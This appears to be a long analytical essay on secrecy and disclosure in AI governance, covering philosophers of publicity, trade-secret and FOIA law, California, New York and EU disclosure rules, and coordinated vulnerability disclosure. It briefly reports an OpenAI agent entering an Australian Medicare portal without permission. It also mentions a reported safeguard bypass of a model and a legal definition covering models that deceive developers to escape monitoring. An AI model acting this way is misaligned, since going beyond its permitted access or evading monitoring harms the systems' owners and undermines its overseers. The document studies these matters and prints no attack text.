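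The philosopher David Luban suggests a repair, which the encyclopedia calls sound. If publicity would defeat a policy, this counts against the policy only when the people who would defeat it have good moral grounds for doing so. Small states defending themselves against conquest have such grounds, but mafiosi running from the police do not.

Luban's version is more useful for the June order. Suppose, though nobody has shown this, that officials used a power over foreign users simply because it was the quickest way to take the models offline for everyone. Announcing such a rule would have given any customer who sued a strong argument that officials were misusing the power, and given a court good grounds to stop them. A rule based on a real concern about foreign military intelligence could have been announced without defeating its purpose. But outsiders cannot apply the test without knowing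 which reason officials had.

The utilitarian Henry Sidgwick defended nearly the opposite of Kant's view in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874). He thought that an action could be right if it stayed secret and wrong if it became known, for example because other people would copy it. A lie might do good in a rare case, but if everyone knew that such lies were acceptable, people would lie more often and trust each other less. Sidgwick added that this opinion should itself stay fairly secret. A government that followed him would have a reason to keep deep secrets, whose existence outsiders do not suspect. His argument assumes that the people keeping the secret have judged the consequences correctly, and nobody else could correct them if they had not.

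### Bok and the burden of proof

In *Secrets* (1982), Bok thinks that lying is wrong unless the liar has a good excuse, but that many secrets need no excuse (quoted in Lee, *Bok*). People need some control over what others know about them. Bok connects this control with a person's identity, plans, actions and property, and says that without it people could not "remain either sane or free" (also quoted in Lee). For example, a patient does not have to explain why she keeps a diagnosis to herself.

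This defense of secrecy is mostly about people's own affairs. An official's file on someone else's AI model is not a personal matter, and she uses it to restrict what others may do. She therefore has no claim to the benefit of the doubt and should have to show why the file must stay secret. Bok also gives a practical reason for suspicion, which is that secret practices "tend to spread and invite abuse" (quoted in Kirkus Reviews, 1982).

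A burden of proof achieves little, however, if an official can meet it by swearing that disclosure would be dangerous, without anyone independent examining the proof. American judges may check a classification, but Sagar writes that they usually accept the agency's prediction of harm. A federal appeals court said in 2003 that it had found it "unwise to undertake searching judicial review" in such cases.

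It is also unclear how much an official should have to prove to justify secrecy. Harm from disclosure lies in the future, so she cannot be certain of it, and requiring certainty would force the release of some very dangerous material. But almost any secret would be allowed if she only had to show that harm was possible. According to Kirkus, Bok believes that no single criterion can settle every case. Officials can reasonably ask to be allowed some uncertainty, but they should at least say what harm they expect, who would suffer it and when the danger is likely to end.

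### Thompson's open debate about secrets

Thompson seeks to keep some secrecy and some accountability by "lifting the veil of secrecy just enough", a phrase Chinen quotes. One way is to delay disclosure, so that officials act in secret and the public judges them once the danger has passed. Another, which Thompson calls second-order publicity, is for citizens or their representatives to debate whether a certain kind of information should be secret, without seeing the information itself.

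He and Gutmann turned this into a standard for governments, which Sagar quotes. A government may keep the details of a policy secret, but it must tell citizens what the policy is and that it is withholding the details. Citizens should be able to debate the policy beforehand and review the details afterward. A government that wanted secret prisons would need public approval for having them, but would not have to say where they were.

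A government could publish the conditions under which it will restrict an AI model while keeping the exact test tasks secret. By contrast, the public knows that the White House has a pre-release framework but cannot read it.

Thompson admits that his proposals do not cover every case. Sometimes the controversial part of a policy is specific to the case, officials cannot reveal it without ruining the policy, and the effects are irreversible. In other cases, even a general discussion would do damage. A government cannot usefully debate whether to exploit a weakness in an enemy's code if the enemy does not know about it. The only remaining options are to let trusted representatives review the policy in private or to debate it in very general terms, and Thompson concedes that neither usually provides enough accountability.

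Sagar objects that the executive decides how much of the debate is safe. He compares having officials calculate the harm of disclosure to "asking the suspect to provide the evidence". For half a century, he writes, US officials rejected requests for even the most general information about the intelligence budget. William Colby, a former director of central intelligence, told Congress that disclosing a single figure would immediately lead to a debate about what it included and why it had changed, and soon to a description of the agencies' activities. By that reasoning, officials can refuse to discuss almost any secret policy, because questions about it tend to lead to questions about the details.

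Delayed disclosure has similar problems. The philosopher Jeremy Bentham thought that for each secret there would be a time when publicity could no longer do harm, but he saw hardly any time limit on secrecy in defense and foreign relations. Officials can also destroy the records in the meantime, as some did during the Iran-Contra affair of the 1980s. Even a later government may keep the records secret. President George W. Bush issued an executive order that allowed a sitting president to withhold the papers of earlier presidents. The papers of Ronald Reagan's administration, in which Bush's father had been vice president, were due to become public shortly afterward.

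These objections are weaker for much of the evidence about AI models. A spy may need protection for decades, but a description of a bypass becomes much less dangerous once the developer blocks the bypass. Anthropic says it had largely blocked the one in Amazon's report by July 1, when Fable 5 returned. After that, the risk of helping attackers was a much weaker reason to withhold a general account of the evidence. Publishing one then could not have restored the nearly three weeks of business that customers had lost, but it could have affected how officials handled the next case.

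Mokrosinska doubts that Thompson has shown, as he set out to, that the same democratic values support both openness and secrecy. He defends openness by appealing to accountability, but he defends secrecy on the grounds that it is sometimes necessary and that citizens can debate it. She suggests that he may be relying on the idea that citizens would consent to some secrets if asked. Her own argument starts from the right to know. People disagree about what information they need from the government, so a democratic legislature has to define the right, and in doing so it also decides what officials may withhold. On this view, FOIA and its exemptions have a common source.

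This is a good argument for letting a legislature decide that some kinds of information may be secret. It does not show that an official was right to treat a particular document as one of those kinds, and most disputes about secret decisions are about whether the official was right.

### Sagar on overseers and leaks

Legislators and judges can read files that the public cannot, which makes them natural candidates to check the executive on the public's behalf. But they depend on the executive for the files, as Sagar points out, and it can limit what they see. Most members of the Senate Intelligence Committee, including Ron Wyden, learned about the Bush administration's warrantless wiretapping from the news.

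Better access would solve part of this problem, but Sagar thinks a deeper one would remain because the overseers would themselves be working in secret. Legislators from the president's party may help conceal mistakes, and legislators from the other party may leak or withhold information for political gain. The public cannot tell whether either is happening. Legislatures in several European countries have more access to intelligence than Congress does, but in 2006 a Council of Europe committee found that some member states had helped with or ignored unlawful secret transfers of prisoners.

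Sagar's standard is too strict in one respect. He argues that citizens have no good reason to trust an overseer unless they can see what the overseer sees. But when people can't check an expert's work, they often judge the expert by independence and track record. Citizens who have never read a classified file can still learn whether a reviewer may demand any document, how often she rules against the government, and whether documents released later support her rulings. This is weaker evidence than the file, but it is a reason to trust some overseers more than others.

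Since official checks often fail, Sagar turns to leaks. The debates of the 2000s over surveillance, secret transfers of prisoners and interrogation began with newspaper reports based on unauthorized disclosures. Because a leak does not depend on the good faith of the people who control the secret, it can reveal abuses they would never disclose. According to the Claremont Review of Books, Sagar's later book reaches a similar conclusion about Congress, because the executive has a "stranglehold" on national security information.

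Sagar defends leaks cautiously. A government cannot legalize them in general without letting every employee overrule the officials responsible for secrets. Leakers and reporters are also unelected private individuals, and the public usually cannot check an anonymous source. Anonymous leaking also differs from the civil disobedience that some people compare it to, because a protester acts openly and accepts the punishment herself, while an anonymous leaker may put other people in danger. A whistleblower who gives her name avoids some of this criticism, but she often suffers greatly for it. Sagar concludes that leaks are worth tolerating only if they tell the public more than it would otherwise learn and do not cause disproportionate new abuse. He hopes that competing journalists will expose one another's mistakes, as they did after Judith Miller of The New York Times published anonymously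 sourced reports about weapons in Iraq that nobody could later find.

The June case shows a weakness in relying on leaks. Much of what the public heard about the government's reasons came from unnamed people, at least one of whom was an official defending the order. Executive officials can use anonymous disclosures to argue their side while avoiding questions about it, so competition among reporters does not help much unless one of them obtains a document.

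### How review makes a secret claim more believable

An outsider who knows only that officials have restricted a model can still ask how likely the model is to be dangerous. The answer depends on how often officials restrict harmless models. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability given new evidence, shows how much this matters. The figures below are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones.

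Suppose that 10% of the models that come to officials' attention are dangerous. Officials restrict 90% of the dangerous models and, because they are cautious or act on poor evidence, 30% of the harmless ones. The probability that a restricted model is dangerous is then

(0.90 × 0.10) / (0.90 × 0.10 + 0.30 × 0.90) = 0.25.

The order has raised the probability that a model is dangerous from 0.10 to 0.25, but three out of four restricted models are still harmless. Now suppose an independent reviewer later examines the secret evidence in every case. Officials who expect this review take more care and restrict only 5% of harmless models. The same order now raises the probability from 0.10 to 0.67.

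| Out of 1,000 models | Without review | With review |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models restricted | 90 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
| Harmless models restricted | 270 of 900 | 45 of 900 |
| Probability that a restricted model is dangerous | 90 / 360 = 0.25 | 90 / 135 = 0.67 |

An outsider sees none of the evidence, whether or not the order is reviewed. Review still makes the order more believable, because officials are less likely to issue an order against a harmless model if a reviewer will check it. Officials who are confident in their evidence therefore have their own reason to want a reviewer.

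The result assumes, among other things, that review does not make officials too timid. If they restricted only 60% of dangerous models, an order under review would still raise the probability to 0.57, but 40 dangerous models would escape restriction instead of 10. That could outweigh the benefit of review if one of those models caused a disaster.

Another assumption is that outsiders trust the review. If they think there is only a 50% chance that the reviewer is independent and sees the whole file, and that otherwise officials behave as they did before, they should expect officials to restrict 17.5% of harmless models. The order then raises the probability to only 0.36. This is a numerical version of Sagar's objection. A reviewer adds little if the executive can mislead them, and even a good reviewer adds little if nobody can confirm their independence.

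The result also depends on the starting figure of 10%. If only 1% of the models were dangerous, the probability would be about 0.15 even with an order under review. The calculation treats every model as either dangerous or harmless, but most of the argument over Fable 5 was about how much danger it added beyond what other models could already do.

Even if all the assumptions hold, officials in the example restrict 45 harmless models. The public can reasonably trust the system's orders more because of its overall record. But a developer whose harmless model is one of the 45 gains nothing from the better average and needs to contest the evidence in its own case.

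## Trade secrets and other commercial confidentiality

A developer contesting an order needs to see the government's evidence. Officials, customers and researchers checking a developer need evidence that the developer holds, and it often refuses to share this on grounds of commercial confidentiality. The developer may mean that the information is a trade secret, or only that it normally keeps the information private. The difference matters because a company can make the second claim about almost any document in its files.

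### The legal tests

Under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, information is a trade secret only if it has economic value because it is secret and its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. Information fails the test if people who could profit from it generally know it or could readily discover it by proper means, such as reading published research or taking apart a product they had bought. The EU's Trade Secrets Directive, also from 2016, has nearly the same test, but information fails it if it is generally known or readily accessible to people who normally deal with that kind of information. California's own definition also depends on value that comes from secrecy, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*.

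Trade secret laws mainly let an owner sue someone who steals a secret or wrongly reveals it. They do not give a company a general right to refuse when another statute requires disclosure. To withhold the information, the company has to find an exception in that statute or argue that the statute is unconstitutional.

FOIA's Exemption 4 is broader than trade secret law because it also covers "confidential" commercial or financial information that an agency obtained from someone outside the federal government. For decades, when a company had been required to hand over information, courts usually asked whether releasing it would cause substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court rejected that test in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). The *Argus Leader*, a South Dakota newspaper, had asked the Agriculture Department how much each store received from food stamps. Six justices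 held that information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. They left open whether the assurance is necessary.

Justice Stephen Breyer, writing for the other three, would also have required genuine harm to the owner's business. He argued that FOIA exists to give the public information it cannot get elsewhere, so a company's habit of keeping something private should not be enough to justify withholding it. A 2016 amendment to FOIA partly meets his concern by requiring an agency to reasonably foresee harm to an interest the exemption protects before withholding information. Judges have disagreed about how much competitive harm the agency must show.

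### Six hard examples

The table applies both tests to material that an AI developer might hold. The answers are only likely outcomes, because a court would look at how each company had treated the material.

| Material | Is it a trade secret? | Could an agency that received it from the developer withhold it under Exemption 4? |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Yes, unless the developer has published them | Yes |
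| Training methods | Usually, if rivals have not published or worked out the same methods | Yes |
| Test scores | Doubtful for a released model that anyone can test; more likely for an unreleased one | Yes, until the developer publishes them |
| A failed safety test | Possibly the details of the design that failed; probably not the fact of failure | Probably, if the developer keeps such results private |
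| An incident report | Possibly the technical details; usually not the date, the victim or the harm | Probably, apart from facts that are already public |
| A customer list | Often, if it took effort to compile and outsiders cannot reconstruct it | Usually |

The failed safety test is the hardest of these. Suppose a developer tries 1,000 dangerous requests on a new filter and 50 get through. Publishing the number might reduce the company's sales, and a rival might quote it in an advertisement, but it would not help the rival build a better filter. American courts have sometimes protected "negative know-how", meaning knowledge of what does not work, because a competitor who learns that an approach fails saves the cost of trying it. That reasoning might protect a description of the filter's design, but it is a poor argument for hiding the number 50. Yet if the developer gave the whole report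 to a federal agency in confidence, the agency could probably withhold the number under Exemption 4.

Exemption 4 is a weaker reason to withhold the results of tests that the government runs itself. A score that the Commerce Department's testing center measured did not come from the developer, although the center's report may include information the developer provided. So commercial confidentiality does not easily explain why the center stopped publishing all its assessments.

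### What frontier developers must disclose

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53 (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 53*, 2025), applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. It places heavier duties on developers that had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. These large developers must each publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight.

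With each new frontier model, a large developer must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results, and say how much outside evaluators were involved. It may redact these documents where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as the need for secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

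The redaction rule resembles a Vaughn index, except that the company explains its redactions without being asked. Readers can learn that a passage is missing and whether the company cites trade secrets or public safety as the reason. But the law does not require the company to send the full text to the state, and it has no procedure for readers to challenge a redaction. Only the attorney general can sue for penalties, which go up to $1 million per violation.

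Developers can also leave out awkward details without redacting them. SB 53 requires summaries of risk assessments, and a company has no duty to mark what a summary omits. The law does forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. This ban should stop a company from reporting only the tests its model passed, but it would be harder to apply to a summary that mentions a failure in very general terms.

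New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, copies most of California's publication and redaction rules. It also requires large developers to describe their frameworks "in detail", a phrase that is not in California's law, and raises the maximum penalty to $3 million for repeated violations. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will receive the incident reports.

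Both states also require large developers to send officials a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, by default every three months. The public does not see these summaries. A developer in California can set a different reasonable schedule by telling the state, while one in New York needs the office's agreement.

European law relies more on confidential disclosure. Margoni and King (2026), in *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act*, describe a system in which the most sensitive information goes to the smallest audience. Under Article 53 of the AI Act (reproduced by Better Regulation), the developer of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, including test results, and provide it to the EU's AI Office and national authorities on request. Companies that build products on the model receive less information, and the developer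 may protect its trade secrets when informing them. The public receives a summary of the content used for training.

The European Commission's voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, adds detail for the most capable models. Developers that sign its safety chapter give the AI Office their risk framework and a report on each model. They also publish summaries of these documents if necessary to assess or reduce the risks, but may remove sensitive commercial information and anything whose disclosure would weaken the safeguards.

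Article 78 of the European Union's AI Act requires officials and everyone else who applies the Act to protect trade secrets and source code. It makes an exception for the cases in Article 5 of the Trade Secrets Directive, which include revealing wrongdoing to protect the general public interest. Under Recital 167, the same duty of confidentiality also covers public and national security and the integrity of criminal and administrative proceedings.

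| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public documents | Risk framework; summaries of risk assessments for new models | Nearly the same | Summary of training content; under the code, shortened risk documents where necessary |
| Explanation of redactions | Character and reason, as far as secrecy allows | The same | No matching rule in the code |
| Confidential documents | Regular summaries of risks from internal use; incident reports | The same | Technical documentation on request; under the code, full risk documents; incident reports |
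| Deadline for first incident report | 15 days; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

European officials can still face exaggerated claims of secrecy. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) warns that companies may treat even basic information about how a system works as proprietary, which would make it harder to enforce the Act's transparency duties. Wolters Kluwer's *Copyright, Compliance, and Confidentiality* mentions the remedy of allowing such claims only if they pass a public interest test. Unlike Exemption 4, the EU's general law on access to documents already has such a test, which requires institutions to release commercially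 sensitive documents if there is an overriding public interest.

### Incident reports and the Medicare portal

California and New York exempt incident reports from their public-records laws. California's legislature reasoned that releasing a report might threaten public safety or hinder the response to an incident. This is a good reason for secrecy during an incident, but the exemption has no end date. The public will instead get annual reports with anonymized totals, starting in 2027 in California and 2028 in New York. Because there are only a few large developers, a detailed description of an incident could easily identify the company involved, so officials may have to choose between including useful detail and keeping the company anonymous.

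New York's exemption may also have a gap. It cites section 1421 of the act for the risk summaries, but the duty to submit them is in section 1422. A requester could therefore argue that the summaries are open to the public, although a court might treat the citation as a drafting mistake.

An Australian case shows how little these reporting rules may cover. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, a model that carries out tasks on a computer by itself, entered a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government heard about it only in September, three months later, which is six times as long as the ordinary California deadline. However, most reporting deadlines would begin when OpenAI discovered the entry, and these dates do not show when that was.

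California's deadline might not have applied, because entering a government portal without permission would not by itself be a critical safety incident under SB 53. Such an incident must involve death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, or a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring in a way that clearly makes a catastrophe more likely. New York uses the same definition.

Even if an incident is reportable, the victim might not learn of it. California's Office of Emergency Services receives the reports and may pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or state agencies, but the law does not mention foreign governments. New York's office may send reports to "other governmental entities", which could include foreign ones. Neither law requires a developer to tell the organization whose system its model entered, though data breach laws might.

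None of the usual reasons for secrecy explains a long delay in telling the portal's owner. A competitor would gain almost nothing from learning the date and the portal's name. If the agent had used a security flaw, publishing the details might have helped attackers, but the owner would have needed those details to fix the flaw. OpenAI might have needed time to find out what its agent had done, but it could have sent a short first warning that left out anything still uncertain.

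### Forced disclosure as a taking of property

Companies can also challenge a disclosure law itself. California's AB 2013 requires developers of publicly available generative AI to post a high-level summary of their training data. According to Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026), an illustrator could use a summary to learn where a dataset came from and when the developer collected it, but the law does not expressly require a searchable list of individual works. xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, sued California in December 2025, three days before the law took effect. It argued that its datasets were "valuable precisely because they are not public" (quoted in Bloomberg Government, *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law*, 2025).

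xAI argues, among other things, that the law takes its property. The Fifth Amendment forbids the government to take private property for public use without just compensation, and the Supreme Court applied this rule to trade secrets in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency health and safety data to sell pesticides. The agency could use the data to assess competitors' products and disclose some of it to the public. The Court held that the data could be property, and that disclosing it could be a taking because it would destroy Monsanto's ability to exclude others from the data.

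The outcome depended on what Monsanto could reasonably expect when it submitted the data. From 1972 to 1978, a statute guaranteed the confidentiality of trade secrets, so disclosing data submitted in those years could be a taking. There was no such guarantee before 1972. After 1978, the law specified in advance which data the agency could disclose, and Monsanto still chose to submit data so that it could sell pesticides. The Court also refused to block the program, because Monsanto could seek compensation afterward.

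By this reasoning, a developer that releases a model after a disclosure law takes effect has a weak claim, because it knew the conditions. Models already on the market are a harder case. According to the legislature's summary in SB 53, AB 2013 covers systems released since January 1, 2022, more than two years before California passed the law. A developer could argue that no law required it to describe its datasets when it chose them. But it would still need to show that a particular fact in the required dataset summary was a trade secret and that nobody had previously promised to disclose such facts.

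xAI has not done this so far. In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continued. PPC Land calls the property claim "too abstract", and Jones Walker's *When Courts Become the Regulator* explains that the judge did not rule that the law was constitutional, only that xAI had failed to show it would probably win. By then Anthropic and OpenAI had already published their summaries, as Hattingh notes in a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI. This suggests that a developer can comply without ruining its business, but xAI might have used sources that its competitors did not.

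The comparison with food labels helps California less than its supporters suggest. Whitmer and Rashkovich (2026), in *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?*, call the summary the equivalent of an ingredient label. But in *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that could have made each cigarette brand's ingredients public, because it would have taken the manufacturers' trade secrets. California may still win, since a general description of a dataset reveals much less than a list of ingredients for each brand. Still, the case shows that a court can find a taking even when the product is dangerous and the public wants to know what is in it.

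### Forced disclosure as compelled speech

xAI also argues that California is forcing it to speak, in violation of the First Amendment. This argument could affect many more laws, according to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*, because almost any disclosure rule requires someone to say something. Courts use several tests for such laws, and the choice often decides the case:

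- Under **strict scrutiny**, the state must have a compelling interest and restrict speech no more than necessary to serve it. Few laws survive. xAI wants this test, partly because it claims that the law discriminates against its viewpoint.
- Under **intermediate scrutiny**, the state needs a substantial interest, and the law must directly advance it without restricting much more speech than necessary. Bernal used this level.
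- Under a more **relaxed test** from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), a state may require factual and uncontroversial statements about a product if they reasonably serve its interest and are not unduly burdensome. California asks for review at about this level.

California says consumers need accurate information to choose between AI products. According to Weld's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers* (2026), the state's brief also claims "an important governmental interest" in transparency, which would help it under the intermediate test. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), which describes a brief supporting the state, argues that accurate information about commercial products deserves relaxed review. xAI told the district court that consumers do not care about training data, according to Whitmer and Rashkovich, who both support the state.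 Even if most consumers never read the summaries, journalists and researchers can use them to inform those who don't.

Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law* quotes xAI's claim that the law is really a "trade secrets-destroying disclosure regime" that gives competitors a roadmap. That claim, if true, would matter under the intermediate and relaxed tests, because a law that destroys valuable secrets for little public benefit is harder to justify. But xAI has not yet explained what secret a high-level summary would reveal.

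The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, heard the appeal on November 18, 2026. *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* (Atkins, 2026) reports that the judges seemed skeptical of xAI's position and mentioned recent rulings that upheld disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change. Popular AI reported that the court had not published a decision by November 28, so Bernal's ruling stands for now and California may enforce the law.

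A victory for California might not settle whether SB 53 is constitutional, because a developer's assessment of whether its model could help cause a catastrophe involves judgment, while the source of a dataset is a fact. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit blocked parts of another California law that would have made social media companies report how they define and moderate categories such as hate speech, because it thought the reports would require the companies to express opinions on controversial subjects. An AI company could make the same objection to publishing its risk assessments. California could reply that SB 53 lets each developer write its own framework and requires it to report what it did and found, which is closer to stating facts about a product.

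Transformer warns that a broad ruling for xAI could threaten SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315, which adds outside audits. Ben Rashkovich, a lawyer for the nonprofit that organized a brief for California, told Transformer that he expected the state to win. He also worried that companies could repeatedly ask courts to suspend such laws, which would keep information from the public during the cases even if the companies eventually lost.

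### How much companies disclose

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is one of the few attempts to compare developers' openness. Researchers at Stanford and other universities score each company out of 100, giving one point for each item of information it discloses. The items cover how the company built its model (such as the data and computing power it used), the model's capabilities and risks, and how people use it after release. The third edition, from December 2025, scored 13 companies, and the average was about 41, down from 58 in 2024.

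IBM received 95 points, Anthropic 46, Google 41, OpenAI 35, and xAI and Midjourney 14 each. The companies were most secretive about their training data, their computing power, and the use and effects of their models. A company can sell AI models while disclosing nearly everything on the list, as IBM did. But IBM was not competing to build the most capable model, so it may have had less to lose by describing its methods.

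The average fell partly because the researchers replaced some of the test's items and added several companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. Meta's score still fell from 60 to 31, and Mistral's from 55 to 18. Companies also earn credit on the index for disclosing information, whether or not it is reassuring or true, so a developer that reports a dangerous result can score higher than one that has a safer model but publishes nothing.

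SB 53 took effect after this edition appeared, so the scores provide little evidence about whether the law works. They do support the legislature's finding that voluntary reporting was not consistent or sufficient, because a spread from 14 to 95 is hard to reconcile with a common standard.

### Could disclosure discourage testing?

A more difficult objection to disclosure is that companies may stop looking for dangers if they have to publish what they find. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2012) models companies that can pay to learn how dangerous their products are. In this economic model, consumers benefit from disclosure once a company has the information, but companies acquire more information when disclosure is voluntary, because they can keep quiet about bad results.

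Suppose, for example, that a safety test costs $1 million and has a 20% chance of finding a serious flaw, and that fixing the flaw before release would save the developer $10 million. The test is worth running, since its expected benefit is $2 million. Now suppose that the developer must publish any flaw immediately and would lose $8 million in sales as a result. Finding a flaw is then worth only $2 million to the developer. The expected benefit falls to $400,000, which is less than the test costs, so the developer is better off not testing.

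The details of the disclosure rule can change this result. If the developer could fix the flaw first and then publish a summary that cost it only $2 million in sales, the expected benefit would be $1.6 million and the test would be worthwhile again. A confidential report to officials might cost even less. Similarly, American pilots can report mistakes to a system run by NASA, which removes their names, and the aviation regulator generally does not use the reports to punish them. Others can then learn from the mistakes, though they learn less if the public sees only totals, as with SB 53's incident reports.

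The strongest reply is that a law can require the tests as well as the disclosure, so that a developer cannot avoid bad results by skipping a test. SB 53 does this only partly. A large developer must follow its own published framework, so it could be penalized for dropping a test it promised to run. But the developer writes the framework and can promise few tests. It can also change the framework later, as long as it publishes the new version and a reason for the change within 30 days.

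Polinsky and Shavell also found that disclosure rules make no difference to testing if companies must pay for all the harm their products cause, even when they were not careless. A company then gains nothing by hiding a danger, because it pays for the harm either way. AI developers do not generally face this kind of liability, and even if they did, a company could not pay for a catastrophe that costs more than it owns.

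Companies can also avoid knowledge after an incident. If a reporting deadline starts only when a developer decides that an incident was serious, the developer can gain time by delaying that decision. New York's 72-hour deadline therefore also starts once a developer has learned enough to reasonably believe that a critical safety incident has occurred, even if it hasn't formally concluded so. California's 15-day deadline starts when the developer discovers the incident, which leaves more room to dispute the starting date.

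## Withholding information that could help attackers

A company that withholds the description of an unrepaired software flaw may be protecting everyone who runs the software, whereas withholding a trade secret mainly protects the company itself. Protecting users is a better reason for secrecy, but companies and officials with other motives for keeping quiet can also use it as an excuse, because outsiders cannot see the information to judge how dangerous it is.

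The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term information hazard for a risk of harm from spreading true information. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) sorts these risks into types, three of which are especially relevant here. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without the details, because someone who learns that a kind of attack works may make the effort to reinvent it. An attention hazard comes from pointing to something already public, because this shows an attacker which of thousands of published facts matters.

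The exact wording that gets past an AI model's safeguards is a data hazard, and an editor can remove it from a report. The redacted report still reveals that a bypass exists, which is an idea hazard. That hazard mostly disappears once people know the bypass exists. After June 12, 2026, everyone who followed the dispute over Fable 5 knew that Amazon had reported a bypass, so a public statement about its severity would not have given anyone the idea.

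Bostrom's definition of an information hazard covers small risks as well as large ones. For example, a street map can help burglars, but nobody proposes to classify it. Calling something an information hazard is therefore not enough to justify withholding it. The case for withholding also depends on how much the information would help an attacker, who else needs it, and whether anything can remove the danger. Software and biology differ most on the last point.

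### Coordinated disclosure

People who find software flaws have a routine for deciding when to publish them, which they call coordinated disclosure. It has five steps:

1. A researcher finds a flaw and confirms that it is real.
2. She reports it privately to the maintainers, the people responsible for the software.
3. The maintainers write and test a fix. They may warn other companies that build on their code, on condition that those companies say nothing yet.
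4. A deadline limits how long the researcher will stay silent.
5. The maintainers release the fix, and the researcher publishes a description, often after users have had some time to install it.

Without a deadline, maintainers might leave a flaw unrepaired for years while their customers knew nothing of it. According to Anthropic, the usual convention is to publish 90 days after discovery, or about 45 days after a fix is available if that comes sooner. Some projects set a condition instead of a date. Bitcoin Core, which maintains the main software for the Bitcoin network, waits until it no longer supports any affected version. In November 2026 it described three flaws that it had fixed about a year earlier, according to Crypto Valley Journal's *Bitcoin Core security flaws*.

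A researcher who cannot reach the maintainers can ask a coordinator for help. In the United States, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) takes reports through an online system called VINCE, as CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program* explains.

The silence in the third and fourth steps depends on trust. Security workers label documents to show who may read them, but the labels have no legal force. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) described at least two embargoes that broke in one week in October. In one case, news of a flaw in the PHP programming language leaked a day early. According to the security company Akamai, a researcher then published a reconstruction of the flaw before a fix existed, and attempted attacks began before most administrators knew about the problem. Akamai also recalled the Heartbleed flaw of 2014, when a handful of companies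 got early notice and advertised that they were already safe while the makers of Linux systems were still unprepared. Because an embargo first protects the people who are told about the flaw, the choice of whom to tell matters to everyone else.

### When to publish: a worked example

An example with invented figures can show what the best date depends on. Suppose 10,000 systems run a program with a serious flaw, and the maintainers need one month to write a fix. At the start of each later month, half of the systems that still lack the fix install it. That leaves 5,000 unprotected in month 2, 2,500 in month 3 and 1,250 in month 4. Attackers who do not know about the flaw have a 5% chance each month of finding it themselves. One unit of exposure is one system left unprotected for one month while attackers know about the flaw.

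If the researcher publishes immediately, attackers have the information from the first day. The exposure is 10,000 in month 1 and 10,000 over all later months combined, for a total of 20,000.

Now suppose she waits until the start of month 5, when about 94% of systems have the fix. The chance that attackers have found the flaw by month *n* is 1 − 0.95^*n*, which rises from 5% in the first month to 18.5% in the fourth. The expected exposure is

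(0.05 × 10,000) + (0.0975 × 5,000) + (0.1426 × 2,500) + (0.1855 × 1,250) + 1,250 ≈ 2,800.

The last term is the exposure of the slowest systems after she publishes. Waiting has removed about 86% of the danger.

The advantage depends on the assumptions, as the table shows. The middle column adds a third option, publishing on the day the fix comes out.

| Assumption | Publish at once | Publish with the fix | Publish in month 5 |
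|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers have a 5% monthly chance of finding the flaw | 20,000 | 10,500 | 2,800 |
| The monthly chance is 50% | 20,000 | 15,000 | 13,400 |
| The chance is 5%, but attackers can work out the flaw from the fix | 20,000 | 10,500 | 10,500 |
| As in the row above, and a public warning halves exposure | 10,000 | 5,500 | 9,900 |

In the second row, secrecy still helps, but much less, because attackers will probably find the flaw anyway. In the third row, attackers can learn about the flaw from the fix by comparing the old program with the new one, so withholding the description achieves nothing once the fix is out. The fourth row adds a benefit of publication, since owners who know about a flaw can switch off the affected feature or install the fix sooner. Here publishing with the fix is clearly best, and waiting until month 5 is nearly as bad as publishing on the first day.

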